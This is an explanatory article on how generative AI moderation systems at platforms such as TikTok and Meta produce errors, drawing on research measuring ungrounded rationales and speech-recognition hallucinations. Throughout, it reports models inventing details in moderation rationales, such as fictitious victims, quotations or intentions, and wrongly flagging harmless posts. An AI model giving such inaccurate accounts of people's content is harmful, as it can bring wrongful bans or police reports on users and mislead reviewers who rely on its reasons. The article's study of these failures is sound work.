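# Errors and Safeguards in Content Moderation by Generative AI

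## How a generative model takes part in a moderation decision

Content moderation means deciding whether material people post online breaks a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. Large platforms receive far more material than people could check. High-traffic video platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, according to *Filter-And-Refine*, by TikTok engineers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025). Platforms have therefore long combined software with human reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years used AI to find spam and abuse and paid contractors such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

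Moderation systems now also use generative models, such as large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to an instruction. Given a written rule and a post, such a model can return a verdict, which states whether the post breaks a rule and which one, and a rationale, which is the text it gives as the reason. Enforcement is what the platform then does, from attaching a label to permanently banning the account or reporting its owner to the police. Each of these can go wrong separately. A correct verdict can come with a false rationale, and a wrong verdict does no harm to the user if a person catches it before the platform acts.

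### Matching, scoring and writing

Platforms and journalists use "AI moderation" for tools that work in quite different ways.

Matching is the simplest method. The platform keeps a database of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from files that people have already judged forbidden. It computes a fingerprint for each upload and looks for an identical or nearly identical one in the database. A match identifies a known file. Matching fails when two unrelated images happen to have similar fingerprints, or when someone has added a harmless file's fingerprint to the database.

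A classifier handles material that nobody has seen before. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it returns a number for each category on a fixed list, for instance 0.93 for nudity. The platform acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. A holiday photograph can wrongly get 0.93 for nudity, but the classifier's output contains no claims about the photograph beyond the label.

A generative model returns prose, and it builds that prose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written, and one of them becomes the next token. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these steps:

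p(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in this product tests whether the sentence is true of the post. Training makes accurate descriptions more probable, but the model can still produce "the man is holding a knife" when the picture contains no man or knife. This is why, of the three tools, only the generative model can invent a description of a post, for example by quoting a slur that nobody wrote.

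The risk of an invented description depends on the form of a model's output rather than on the type of model. An LLM that can only answer "Yes" or "No" cannot invent a description, and neither can a classifier that only assigns labels. A user who receives a false explanation cannot tell from the wording which tool was at fault, because a platform can attach a stock sentence, such as "your post contains hate speech", to a classifier's label.

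Four terms describe the errors of all these tools. A false positive is permitted content, or a blameless account, that a system judges to break a rule. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule. Meta uses the word similarly in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), for the share of removals that were correct. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of all items examined that break the rule. A platform that raises its threshold for flagging posts usually increases precision but lowers recall, because it wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more violations.

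### One post, from upload to penalty

In a hypothetical case, a woman uploads a forty-second video of herself cutting up a fish. Speaking Portuguese, she tells her brother, who is filming, that she will kill him if he touches it, and they both laugh.

The platform first converts the video into a form the model can process. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the sound and a vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images) receives the transcript along with frames from the video. A platform may add a translation step if its model works better in English. Each conversion loses information. Here the transcript includes the words "I'll kill you" but not the laughter, while the frames show the knife. Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at TikTok, say that the system misses violations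 that tone or background sound would reveal, and also penalises risky words that the original sound and picture would have shown to be harmless. Transcription is also much better in some languages than in others. TikTok's own model had an error rate of 5.47% in Portuguese and 45.50% in Arabic on FLEURS, a public test of multilingual speech recognition.

TikTok built a model that takes in the sound itself. An encoder turns the sound wave into numerical representations, and a small connecting network converts them into the form that the language model already uses for text and video frames. Ye and colleagues compared this with the transcript method on TikTok's own test sets, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a system ranks violations above permitted posts (1 is perfect). The score rose from 0.447 to 0.554 for sexual content and from 0.559 to 0.580 for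 violence, though the margins of error for violence overlap widely. Part of the gain came from retraining the rest of the model. When the engineers replaced the transcript with sound and left the rest unchanged, the scores rose by 0.041 for sexual content and 0.003 for violence.

The next step is a lightweight filter meant to screen out the great majority of uploads that carry little risk. The fish video contains a knife and looks a little like videos of real threats, so the filter passes it on.

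The generative model then receives a prompt containing the rule on violent threats, the transcript, the frames and perhaps the caption, with an instruction to return a verdict and a rationale. A good response would describe the video as a joke between relatives that breaks no rule. A bad one might read: "Violation. The speaker points a knife at a man and threatens to kill him." The threat has some basis in the transcript, but the model made up the man, who appears in no frame.

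An ordinary program receives this response and applies thresholds set by staff to the verdict, any confidence score and perhaps the account's earlier violations. It then removes the video, bans the account or sends the case to a person. In this design, the program never reads the rationale. The word "violation" alone triggers the removal, and the sentence about the invented man and the knife can appear in the notice or on a reviewer's screen without being checked.

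Software sends human reviewers selected cases, typically ones that are uncertain or severe or that other users have reported. Models now do part of this selection too. According to TechRound, Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 described LLMs that take apparently harmless posts out of the review queue when the models' confidence is high. A model can therefore keep a case from human review either by removing a post or by clearing one that a person would otherwise have examined.

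The user may then appeal. In March 2026, Meta (2026) promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement. Four months later, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that wrongly banned users could often appeal only through more AI.

### A worked architecture: Filter-And-Refine

Few platforms publish how their moderation systems fit together, which makes the design that Wang and colleagues published in July 2025 useful. Running a multimodal LLM on every upload would have been too expensive for TikTok, so they put a cheap stage, the router, before an expensive one, the ranker.

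The router compares new videos with a bank of "seed videos", which are known examples of high-risk material. A network converts each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for videos with similar content, and the router sends a new video to the ranker if its embedding is close to that of a seed. Annotators pick some seeds by hand, and a clustering algorithm finds others near the centres of groups of similar videos. The method resembles matching against known material, but it looks for similar content rather than the same file. Staff can adapt the router to a new kind of violation by adding seeds, without labelled training data. In live use, the router discarded 97.5% of traffic. A violation unlike any seed may never reach the ranker, and Wang and colleagues list missed detections among the system's limitations.

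The ranker is LLaVA, an openly published design that joins an image encoder to a language model, in this case one with about seven billion parameters. It receives visual features of the video and a question about a particular kind of violation. The engineers trained it to reply with one token, Yes or No. Software then takes the raw scores that the model gave to the two tokens, ℓ(Y) and ℓ(N), and converts them into a probability:

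p(Y) = exp(ℓ(Y)) / (exp(ℓ(Y)) + exp(ℓ(N)))

TikTok in effect uses the generative model as a scoring tool, and can set a threshold on p(Y) as it would with any classifier. The ranker can score a video incorrectly, but it generates no rationale that could misstate the video's contents to the user.

Without special training, LLaVA did badly at moderation. Wang and colleagues measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at whichever threshold gave the best result. The unmodified LLaVA scored 31.32 out of 100, while a traditional multimodal classifier scored 36.81. After training on 300,000 examples, a third of them moderation cases, the best version of LLaVA scored 61.29. That is about 24 points higher than the classifier, a relative improvement of 66.5%, which is the paper's headline figure. The new model needed only 2% as much human-labelled data as the classifier.

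In a smaller comparison, the engineers tried four prompts, one of which gave the model a definition of the violation before the questions. It scored 60.84, slightly below the 61.29 for a prompt that asked the questions without the definition. The gap is small and the paper gives no margin of error, but the result suggests that a model with this kind of training gets the rule mostly from labelled examples, and that a platform hoping to change such a model's verdicts by rewording the prompt should test whether that works.

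These scores come from 50,000 videos that had already passed the router, so they leave out any videos the router wrongly discarded. Wang and colleagues also ran a live comparison on twelve kinds of violation. Automatic actions rose by 41% on average (range 22% to 66%), and the precision of the whole system improved by 19%. The two-stage design cost 1.5% as much as running the LLM on all traffic would have.

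Removing more content at higher precision is a better result than removing more content alone. But the number of users who had content wrongly removed may still have risen, because a larger number of removals can include more mistakes even when a smaller share of them are mistakes. The paper omits the precision before the change, which is needed to check this. It is also unclear whether the 19% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, because the paper uses the percent sign for both elsewhere.

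### How far deployment has gone

In about a year, Meta went from making claims about LLMs in particular policy areas to using them for a large part of its review queue. In May 2025 it wrote that LLMs were beginning to perform better than people "for select policy areas" (quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). In December it reported a test in which an LLM beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It also announced a transition over "the next few years" that would reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate.

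Meta's March 2026 announcement repeated that timescale. The company said that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. It also claimed that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. The post does not name the type of model used for content enforcement, but Bloomberg Law reported that the tools being tested were built on LLMs.

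By June, Meta's shift to AI moderation looked faster. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios and attributes to Meta itself the similar claim that AI does 50% of its content review. That headline applies the 90% to staff, while the Financial Times applied it only to some types of moderation task. The Financial Times's 50% is a share of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, so it excludes whatever Meta's older software had always decided without them.

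According to heise online, Meta trained these models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals and has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Some employees objected to the speed of the rollout. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for this pace, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta rejected the criticism, citing its own tests, in which the models made fewer errors than people.

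Meta has since added more LLMs. In October 2026 it announced one that looks for "signposting", meaning advertisements that seem innocent but lead to child sexual abuse material on other sites (The New Indian Express, *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India*). In late November Meta employees told the Guardian that automated tools were removing legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, after layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's reply that it "began experimenting" with more advanced systems earlier in the year and that users can appeal. "Experimenting" understates the systems' use, since they had taken over half the review requests by June. The employees'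 complaints concern AI moderation in general, and neither article traces a particular wrongful removal to an LLM.

Wang and colleagues report that their two-stage system is in production at TikTok, where Ye and colleagues' audio-visual model now runs across more than 100 regions and more than 100 languages. They also cite TikTok's European transparency report for July to December 2025, which counted about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them without human review. That percentage includes removals by any tool, so it does not show how much generative models contributed.

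Nobody has published how many verdicts come with a model-written rationale. TikTok's ranker produces no rationales, and Ye and colleagues test how well their model ranks posts, but not any written reasons. Meta's announcements of December 2025 and March 2026 do not describe what its enforcement models output. The share of review that LLMs have taken over is therefore a poor indicator of how many users are exposed to invented descriptions of their posts.

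## What counts as an unsupported claim about a post

In a constructed example, a coach posts a video of his under-twelves football team with the caption "Proud of these kids. We're going to kill them on Saturday". A generative model returns the verdict "violation: violent threat", with the rationale "The user threatens to kill the children in the video on Saturday."

The caption contains the words "kill them on Saturday", and the video shows children, but the model has supplied the wrong target for the quotation. Taken alone, "them" could refer to "these kids", but the coach has just praised the kids and "we" most naturally includes them, so "them" almost certainly means Saturday's opponents. A hurried reviewer could easily miss this error, because a search of the caption for "kill" will find the word.

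An unsupported claim is a statement about a user's content or conduct that the content and the available context do not support. A fabricated claim is an unsupported claim that asserts a specific detail that is absent, such as a word, an object or an act. The claim that the coach threatened the children is fabricated, since the coach made no such threat. A rationale is grounded if someone looking at the post could confirm each of its factual statements.

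An unsupported claim about a post is slightly different from a "hallucination", the usual word for AI errors of this sort. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies that word to plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information, whereas an unsupported claim may be true. If the model writes that the coach's team lost to the same opponents last month, it may be right, but a platform should not rely on that unless something in the post or the account shows it.

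The social network X accepts in *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* that some posts seem abusive in isolation but not within a longer conversation or relationship. In certain situations, it acts only if the target of the supposed abuse has complained. Anyone who checks a rationale therefore needs to decide beforehand whether to compare it with the caption and video alone, or also with the replies and the account's history.

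The choice of target can also change how a platform treats a post. Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy protects everyone from death threats, and children from milder threats as well. A veiled threat breaks the rule only if the context supports that reading, and Meta lists the target being a child as one such signal. If a model invents a child as the target, it can therefore supply the context needed to find a violation. Meta also disables accounts and works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm, so the same false detail could bring a much heavier penalty.

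### The kinds of unsupported claim

Some rationales mention words or objects that are not in the post. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models 500 memes from a public hate-speech test set and read the models' justifications. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but based its justification on the phrase "the most dangerous people on the planet", which the meme does not contain. The four models are now old, so the example illustrates the error but does not show how often current models make it. An equivalent error in the coach's video would be describing a boy with a corner flag as holding a rifle.

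In other cases the words are in the post, but the model misidentifies who said them or whom they are aimed at, as it did with the coach. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example from a meme of two penguins from the film *Madagascar*, with the subtitle "Sorry sir, no dice". The model attributed the line to Kwazii, a character from a different cartoon who isn't in the meme. The same mistake is serious when a woman posts a screenshot of abuse she has received and the model treats it as if she wrote it.

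A model may also invent an intention. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected comments that human annotators had judged harmless but language models had flagged as toxic, and asked for explanations. For the comment "Can you read?", a GPT model answered that the writer probably intended to belittle or mock someone's intelligence. Three words without context cannot establish that. However, the prompt told the model to explain why the comment was toxic and to describe the likely person behind it, so the model could hardly comply without inventing something. Any platform that has a model justify a verdict already reached runs the same risk.

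Invented context or history is harder to spot, because the background may be true in general. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a system in which a language model writes background information about a post and a classifier then judges the two together. One post warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right online movement, ruins people's lives. Once the system added a long passage about groypers and their hateful ideology, the classifier labelled the warning as hateful. The system wrongly flagged 187 non-hateful posts (4.4%) that the version without added context had judged correctly, and missed 158 hateful posts that the simpler version had caught. In the coach's case, a model that never received his earlier posts might invent a history by writing that "this user has repeatedly threatened the opposing team".

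Finally, the model may cite a rule that does not fit. Calling a post hate speech means claiming that it attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion, and that claim is unsupported if the post attacks nobody for such a characteristic. This confusion is common even in tools that write no rationale. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that automated detection scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of them were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group. Some of those tweets may well have broken another rule, such as one against harassment.

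### Misjudgements and contested readings

A model can describe a post accurately and still judge it wrongly. Suppose the rationale for the coach's post had been: "The caption contains the words 'We're going to kill them on Saturday'. The rule forbids threats of death." Anyone can confirm both statements, but the model would be wrong to apply the rule to an ordinary sporting boast.

That error is more obvious under some rules than others. X's *Violent Content* (2025) explicitly allows hyperbolic speech in discussions of sporting events, which covers the coach. Meta exempts threats made in the context of contact sports, but only "less severe" ones, so a model that read the exemption literally could decide that it does not cover threats to kill. The same policy also commits Meta to distinguishing casual statements from credible threats, which should clear the coach. A platform can address this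 kind of misjudgement by clarifying the rule or giving the model better examples. Neither step will reliably stop a model from inventing a victim, so the platform also needs to compare the rationale with the post.

Exaggeration falls between misjudgement and invention. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations that language models had written for texts flagged as hate speech. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation tended to add information to support the verdict, some of it irrelevant or excessive. Annotators also remarked that explanations occasionally overstated a text's toxicity. The coach's caption mentions killing once, so it is false to say that it "repeatedly calls for violence", though calling it "aggressive" is a defensible opinion.

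Informed people also disagree about some posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, considered a comment about sending certain people to Piazzale Loreto, the square in Milan where Mussolini's corpse was displayed in April 1945. A reader may take this as a veiled death threat, while the commenter called it a "friendly antifa comment". Both readings start from the same words and historical event, so a rationale that explained the reference and concluded that the comment was probably a threat would be grounded, even if the Board or the commenter disagreed. If the rationale added "the user names the people he plans to kill", that claim would be unsupported on either reading unless the comment named them.

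### Four combinations of verdict and rationale

The verdict and the rationale can be right or wrong independently. The correct verdict on the coach's post is that it breaks no rule.

| Verdict | Rationale | Example for the coach's post |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Grounded | No violation. The caption praises the kids and uses "kill" in the sense of winning a match. |
| Right | Ungrounded | No violation. A banner in the video says "Cup Final", so "kill" means win. (The video contains no banner.) |
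| Wrong | Grounded | Violation. The caption contains the words "We're going to kill them". |
| Wrong | Ungrounded | Violation. The user threatens to kill the children in the video. |

A model can also give an unsupported reason when it wrongly leaves a post up. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe a meme that encourages people to drink bleach as a cure for a virus. A model mistook the bleach bottle for cough drops and cleared the meme as a political joke.

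A false reason can do harm even when the model's verdict is right. If a platform removes the misogynistic meme that LLaVA flagged and copies the rationale into its notice, the user may look for the quoted phrase, fail to find it and appeal. A reviewer who checks only the stated reason could restore a meme that breaks the rules. If the user never appeals, she still learns nothing from the notice about what to avoid.

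A false reason may also lead to the wrong penalty. A crude insult may deserve removal under a harassment rule, but if the rationale misdescribes it as a threat against a child, the user could face a permanent ban or a police report for something she did not do.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy tests count all these cases as successes. Their examples also show that a rationale can be grounded in the post and still miss what makes it hateful. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme as hateful, but justified the label by treating the meme's stock format as derogatory and ignored the words that made it racist, "is this a shooting range". A check for invented details alone could have passed this rationale, because the format really was in the picture. Such a check also can't establish whether a rationale describes what produced the verdict.

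### Measuring ungrounded rationales

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who work at the Harbin Institute of Technology, measured how often the rationales of moderation models contain errors of these kinds. They used five openly available vision-language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and four collections of memes:

- Harm-C has 3,544 memes about COVID-19.
- Harm-P has 3,552 about American politics.
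- MAMI has 11,000, labelled for misogyny.
- PrideMM has 5,063 about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

The simplest method they tested was direct reasoning. The model was told to describe the meme, explain step by step why it was or was not harmful, and give a verdict. They compared this with eight more elaborate methods. Three added stages of text, for example by having two copies of a model debate the meme. The other five let the model examine parts of the picture, typically by cropping or zooming.

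To check the descriptions, they split each rationale into short clauses and set aside those that offered analysis or opinion. A language model then broke the remaining clauses into single facts, and a vision-language model looked at the meme and answered yes or no to whether it supported each one. The visual evidence score is the number of supported facts divided by the number stated:

visual evidence score = supported visual facts / all visual facts stated

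Suppose a rationale for the coach's video makes four claims: there are children, there are eight of them, their shirts are red, and one holds a rifle. If only the rifle claim is wrong, the rationale scores 3/4, or 75 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The published figures are averages of these scores over all the rationales for a dataset.

A rationale can describe a picture perfectly and still misstate what is harmful about it, so the study also measured three attribution errors:

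- Over-flagging means that the model flags a harmless meme and attributes some harm to it.
- Under-flagging means that it clears a harmful meme and names no harm.
- Mis-attribution means that it correctly flags a harmful meme but names the wrong harm, such as an attack on an individual when the label names a community.

The safety attribution score combines the rates of the three errors:

safety attribution score = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution) / 3

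Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculated this score only for rationales in which the checking model had found no unsupported visual facts, to separate errors of description from errors of interpretation.

### What the study found

With direct reasoning on Harm-C, the 7-billion-parameter model had a visual evidence score of 73.3, so about a quarter of the visual facts it stated were unsupported. The share of rationales with at least one unsupported fact was probably much higher. If each rationale contained five facts and errors fell at random, only about 21% of rationales (0.733⁵) would have no errors. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise the share of rationales without errors.

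The table gives accuracy and then the visual evidence score for each of the two models in the paper's main results. U-CoT+ is one of the text-based methods.

| Dataset | 7B, direct reasoning | 32B, direct reasoning | 32B, U-CoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 66.4 / 73.3 | 60.5 / 69.1 | 72.6 / 59.1 |
| Harm-P | 56.9 / 76.4 | 60.3 / 74.5 | 60.6 / 65.3 |
| MAMI | 71.4 / 81.4 | 69.3 / 80.6 | 73.3 / 68.8 |
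| PrideMM | 60.2 / 75.7 | 62.5 / 73.8 | 66.7 / 63.9 |

On Harm-C, U-CoT+ raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.5 to 72.6 but lowered its evidence score from 69.1 to 59.1. A platform choosing between the two methods on accuracy alone would have picked the one that made more false statements about the pictures. U-CoT+ lowered the evidence score for all five models on all four datasets, by 3.5 to 20.4 points.

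This result is surprising because U-CoT+ was partly meant to prevent such errors. Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025), who designed it, argued in *Read as You See* that models are prone to hallucination when they interpret a complicated picture and judge it at the same time. Their method first asks a small vision-language model a series of questions about the people shown, including their race, gender and any disability. A text-only model then merges the answers into a description and judges the meme from that. The model that writes the rationale is not given the picture, so it cannot correct an error in the description. That may explain the lower scores, although Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They also left out the separate transcript of the meme's text that the method can take as input, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

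Accuracy and grounding sometimes improved together. Thyme, a method that trains the model to crop and manipulate images, raised the smaller model's accuracy on PrideMM by 14.4 points and its evidence score by 1.8. Overall, the results show that a method's accuracy is a poor guide to its grounding. They don't show whether, within one method, wrong verdicts come with more invented details than right ones, as the extra details in *Explain the Flag* suggest.

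A larger model did not describe the memes more reliably either. With direct reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower evidence score than the smaller one on all four datasets. According to the paper, increasing a model's size does not eliminate hallucination, but the larger model did score higher on attribution, at 80.5 to 89.4 compared with 72.7 to 80.7.

Models were more often wrong about attributes, such as colours and numbers, and about relations, such as who is holding what, than about which things were present. Access to image tools helped little, partly because models rarely used them well. With DyFo, a method that lets the model decide when to inspect part of an image, the smaller model used a tool on only 21% to 28% of memes and cropped to less than 85% of the picture on 12% to 15% of them. Another model, Qwen3-32B-VL, used tools more often, on 65.4% of MAMI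 memes, but its evidence score was 80.8, compared with 85.5 for direct reasoning.

The paper's later pages break down the attribution errors for three more models. The over-flagging columns give scores where higher is better, so the error rate is 100 minus the score. With direct reasoning, over-flagging ranged from 2.7% to 19.4%, under-flagging from 1.2% to 34.8% and mis-attribution from 8.5% to 45.1%. The highest over-flagging rate for any method was 66.7%, for U-CoT+ with the Qwen3.5-27B model on Harm-P. One of the method's guidelines is not to assume a playful or humorous tone, which would be bad advice for the coach's caption. But this guideline cannot fully explain the high rate, because U-CoT+ had an over-flagging rate of zero with a different model on Harm-C.

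Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fabricate harm than to overlook it, but in these later results that depends on the subject of the meme. With direct reasoning, all three models had higher over-flagging than under-flagging rates on the COVID-19 and politics memes, but higher under-flagging rates on the misogyny memes.

### How far to trust the figures

The models in the study are small and openly available, and the two in the main results date from 2025. The study did not test Meta's Muse Spark or TikTok's in-house models, so its percentages cannot be used as error rates for those platforms. Memes are also unusual because they combine film characters with unrelated text, which gives a model many chances to misidentify something. A plain video of a football team might produce fewer errors, or different ones.

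Another difficulty is that a model did the checking. The procedure comes from *FaithScore* (2023), which compared its scores with human judgements and found a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a newer checking model that may do better, but they report no comparison with human judgement. The checker, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, also appears to be the same as, or closely related to, one of the five models tested, and models may be more likely to accept descriptions like their own. In one of the paper's examples, the picture was too blurred to read the text, and the researchers simply accepted the checker's answer.

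The score also counts every unsupported fact equally, whether or not it is relevant to the verdict. One rationale said a social media post about the comedy *Red Dwarf* had "4 replies" when the picture showed 461 comments, an error that does not accuse the user of wrongdoing. The same analysis counted "played by Chris Barrie" as a hallucination because the picture contained no cast list, although Barrie does play the character. An evidence score of 73.3 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the accusations against users were false.

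Conversely, some false accusations could get past both scores. Suppose the rationale for the coach's post read: "The video shows children in football kit. The caption says 'We're going to kill them on Saturday'. The user threatens to kill the children." The procedure would probably set the last sentence aside as analysis, confirm the rest and award full marks for evidence. The model that judges over-flagging is given only the rationale, which omits "Proud of these kids". It is also told to accept any harmful reading that at least one reasonable reader could accept, so it might well accept this one.

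Those instructions also differ from the paper's formulas. The formula for under-flagging counts every harmful meme that the model clears without naming a harm, including ordinary misses in which the model overlooks a slur and invents nothing. The instructions count a case only if the rationale acknowledges clearly harmful content and then explains it away. For over-flagging, the formula counts any harmless meme flagged with a stated harm, while the instructions require that no reasonable reader could accept the accusation. The published rates presumably follow the instructions, in which case they leave out many plain mistakes.

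The rates are also hard to convert into numbers of users, because the paper does not report how many rationales each rate covers. The attribution test included only rationales without a visual error, and U-CoT+ may have produced few of them. Several of the worst over-flagging scores, such as 33.3, 37.5 and 50.0, are consistent with very small groups. The rate of 66.7% could in principle represent two cases out of three.

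Attribution scores also depend on the labels. Pan and colleagues note that annotators struggle to label memes consistently because the meaning is often implicit and depends on what each annotator knows. Some labels are also poorly suited to scoring attribution. In MAMI, a meme can belong to several types of misogyny, but the judge had to choose one. In PrideMM, the reference label was the meme's stance towards the movement, not the reason it is harmful. That choice of label may partly explain why PrideMM had the highest mis-attribution rates under direct reasoning for all three models.

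Human ratings from another study support the finding that rationales are often unreliable. *ExPO-HM* (2025) trained models to explain a meme before classifying it. Annotators scored the rationales from 0 to 4 for how well they helped a reader understand why a meme was hateful or harmless. Rationales averaged 1.6 with a standard training method and 2.2 with the paper's own method. A score of 2 meant a rationale was incomplete or partly incorrect, and a moderator could use it only after major edits.

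## Why models assert things the content does not show

Ye and colleagues point out that similar failures can have different causes, so an engineer cannot tell from a false statement alone which part of the system to repair. Suppose a model's rationale falsely states that a man in a video threatened to stab his neighbour. Speech-recognition software may have inserted the threat into the transcript, or a translation program may have changed who was threatening whom. The model may also have received an accurate transcript and invented the neighbour.

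### Errors in converting speech

Much of the evidence on conversion errors concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed every recording twice, in April and May 2023. Invented passages tended to differ between the two runs while correct ones stayed the same, so the researchers compared the transcripts to find suspicious passages and checked these by hand. In 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody said. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses inventions that appear in both transcripts.

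Some of Whisper's additions would be serious in a moderation case. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about "a terror knife" in which he "killed a number of people". Another speaker told a story about a girl who calls her father to rescue a cat, and Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Over the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and 19% of these, or about one in 440 of all the transcripts, included violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes.

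OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings the following month, Whisper still invented text for 12 of them. Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the same recordings, which led the researchers to call the problem specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any recording on which only a competitor failed.

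Newer recognisers from other developers do have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several on noise files whose correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%.

Whisper is still widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested its large-v3 version on clips without speech. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background hiss, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Koenecke and colleagues tested recordings of people talking, so these rates do not show that Whisper has got worse since 2023. Rates for audio without speech also vary between studies. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same version wrote something for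 40.3% of inputs, and notes that the rate depends on clip length.

Whisper can invent text because it produces a transcript one token at a time, as an LLM does, using probabilities that depend on both the sound and the patterns of language it learned in training. When the sound carries little information, the probabilities come mainly from those patterns, which favour fluent sentences. To write nothing, Whisper must stop immediately, which Zolkepli describes as the thing it does worst. The 2023 results are consistent with this explanation. Recordings that led to invented text had a slightly larger share of silence or background noise on average (29%, compared with 26% for the others).

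*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by masking 30% of the audio in a set of recordings. Whisper's small version made 51,797 insertions, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase. The large version made 10,365, with 35% in loops. Qwen3 models hardly looped. A reviewer can easily recognise a loop as a malfunction, but an insertion that does not repeat may read like ordinary speech.

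How much this matters to a platform depends on what its users upload. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for obvious failures, such as long repetitions or words transcribed where a separate detector found no voice. He found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.01% of clips from a collection of carefully read speech. Social media videos are presumably closer to the YouTube audio. Many of the invented phrases are harmless, however. On real recordings without voices, 53.6% of the large version's outputs exactly matched a phrase on a list of those known to appear in Whisper's invented text, such as "thank you for watching".

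Making a recogniser less likely to invent words can also make it miss real speech. One version, retrained partly on noise, wrote words for only 16.7% of the background-hiss clips, but it correctly transcribed just 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. A platform using it would get fewer invented threats and would probably miss more real ones. Zolkepli did better by training on both noise and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. His best model wrote words for one of the 42 background-hiss clips and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

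### When the next model takes the transcript as given

In a transcript, an invented sentence looks the same as a real one. If the transcript wrongly includes "he killed a number of people", a moderation model can quote the sentence accurately in a rationale that is false about the video. Checking the quotation against the transcript will not reveal the error.

The model could in principle notice that the sentence does not belong. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) gave language models a definition of invented text and five examples, then asked them to identify transcripts that contained it. Gemini Flash 2 found 35.7% of these transcripts. GPT-4o mini found 62.6%, but only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged contained invented text. Performance fell severely when the researchers removed the correct text from the prompt, and a moderation model never has that text. Both models are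 old, and a newer one might do better, especially if it can compare the transcript with the video frames. The tested models were also told to look for invented text, whereas a moderation prompt usually asks only whether the post breaks a rule.

### Translation and sampled frames

Translation can add an accusation because languages differ in what a sentence has to specify. In a constructed example, a Spanish speaker posts about her father's stressful job and writes "Lo va a matar", meaning "It's going to kill him". Spanish lets her leave out the subject, and the same words can also mean "She's going to kill him". English needs a subject, so a program that translates the sentence alone has to choose one. If it chooses "she", the moderation model receives what looks like a report of a planned murder, and nothing in the English shows that the Spanish left the subject open.

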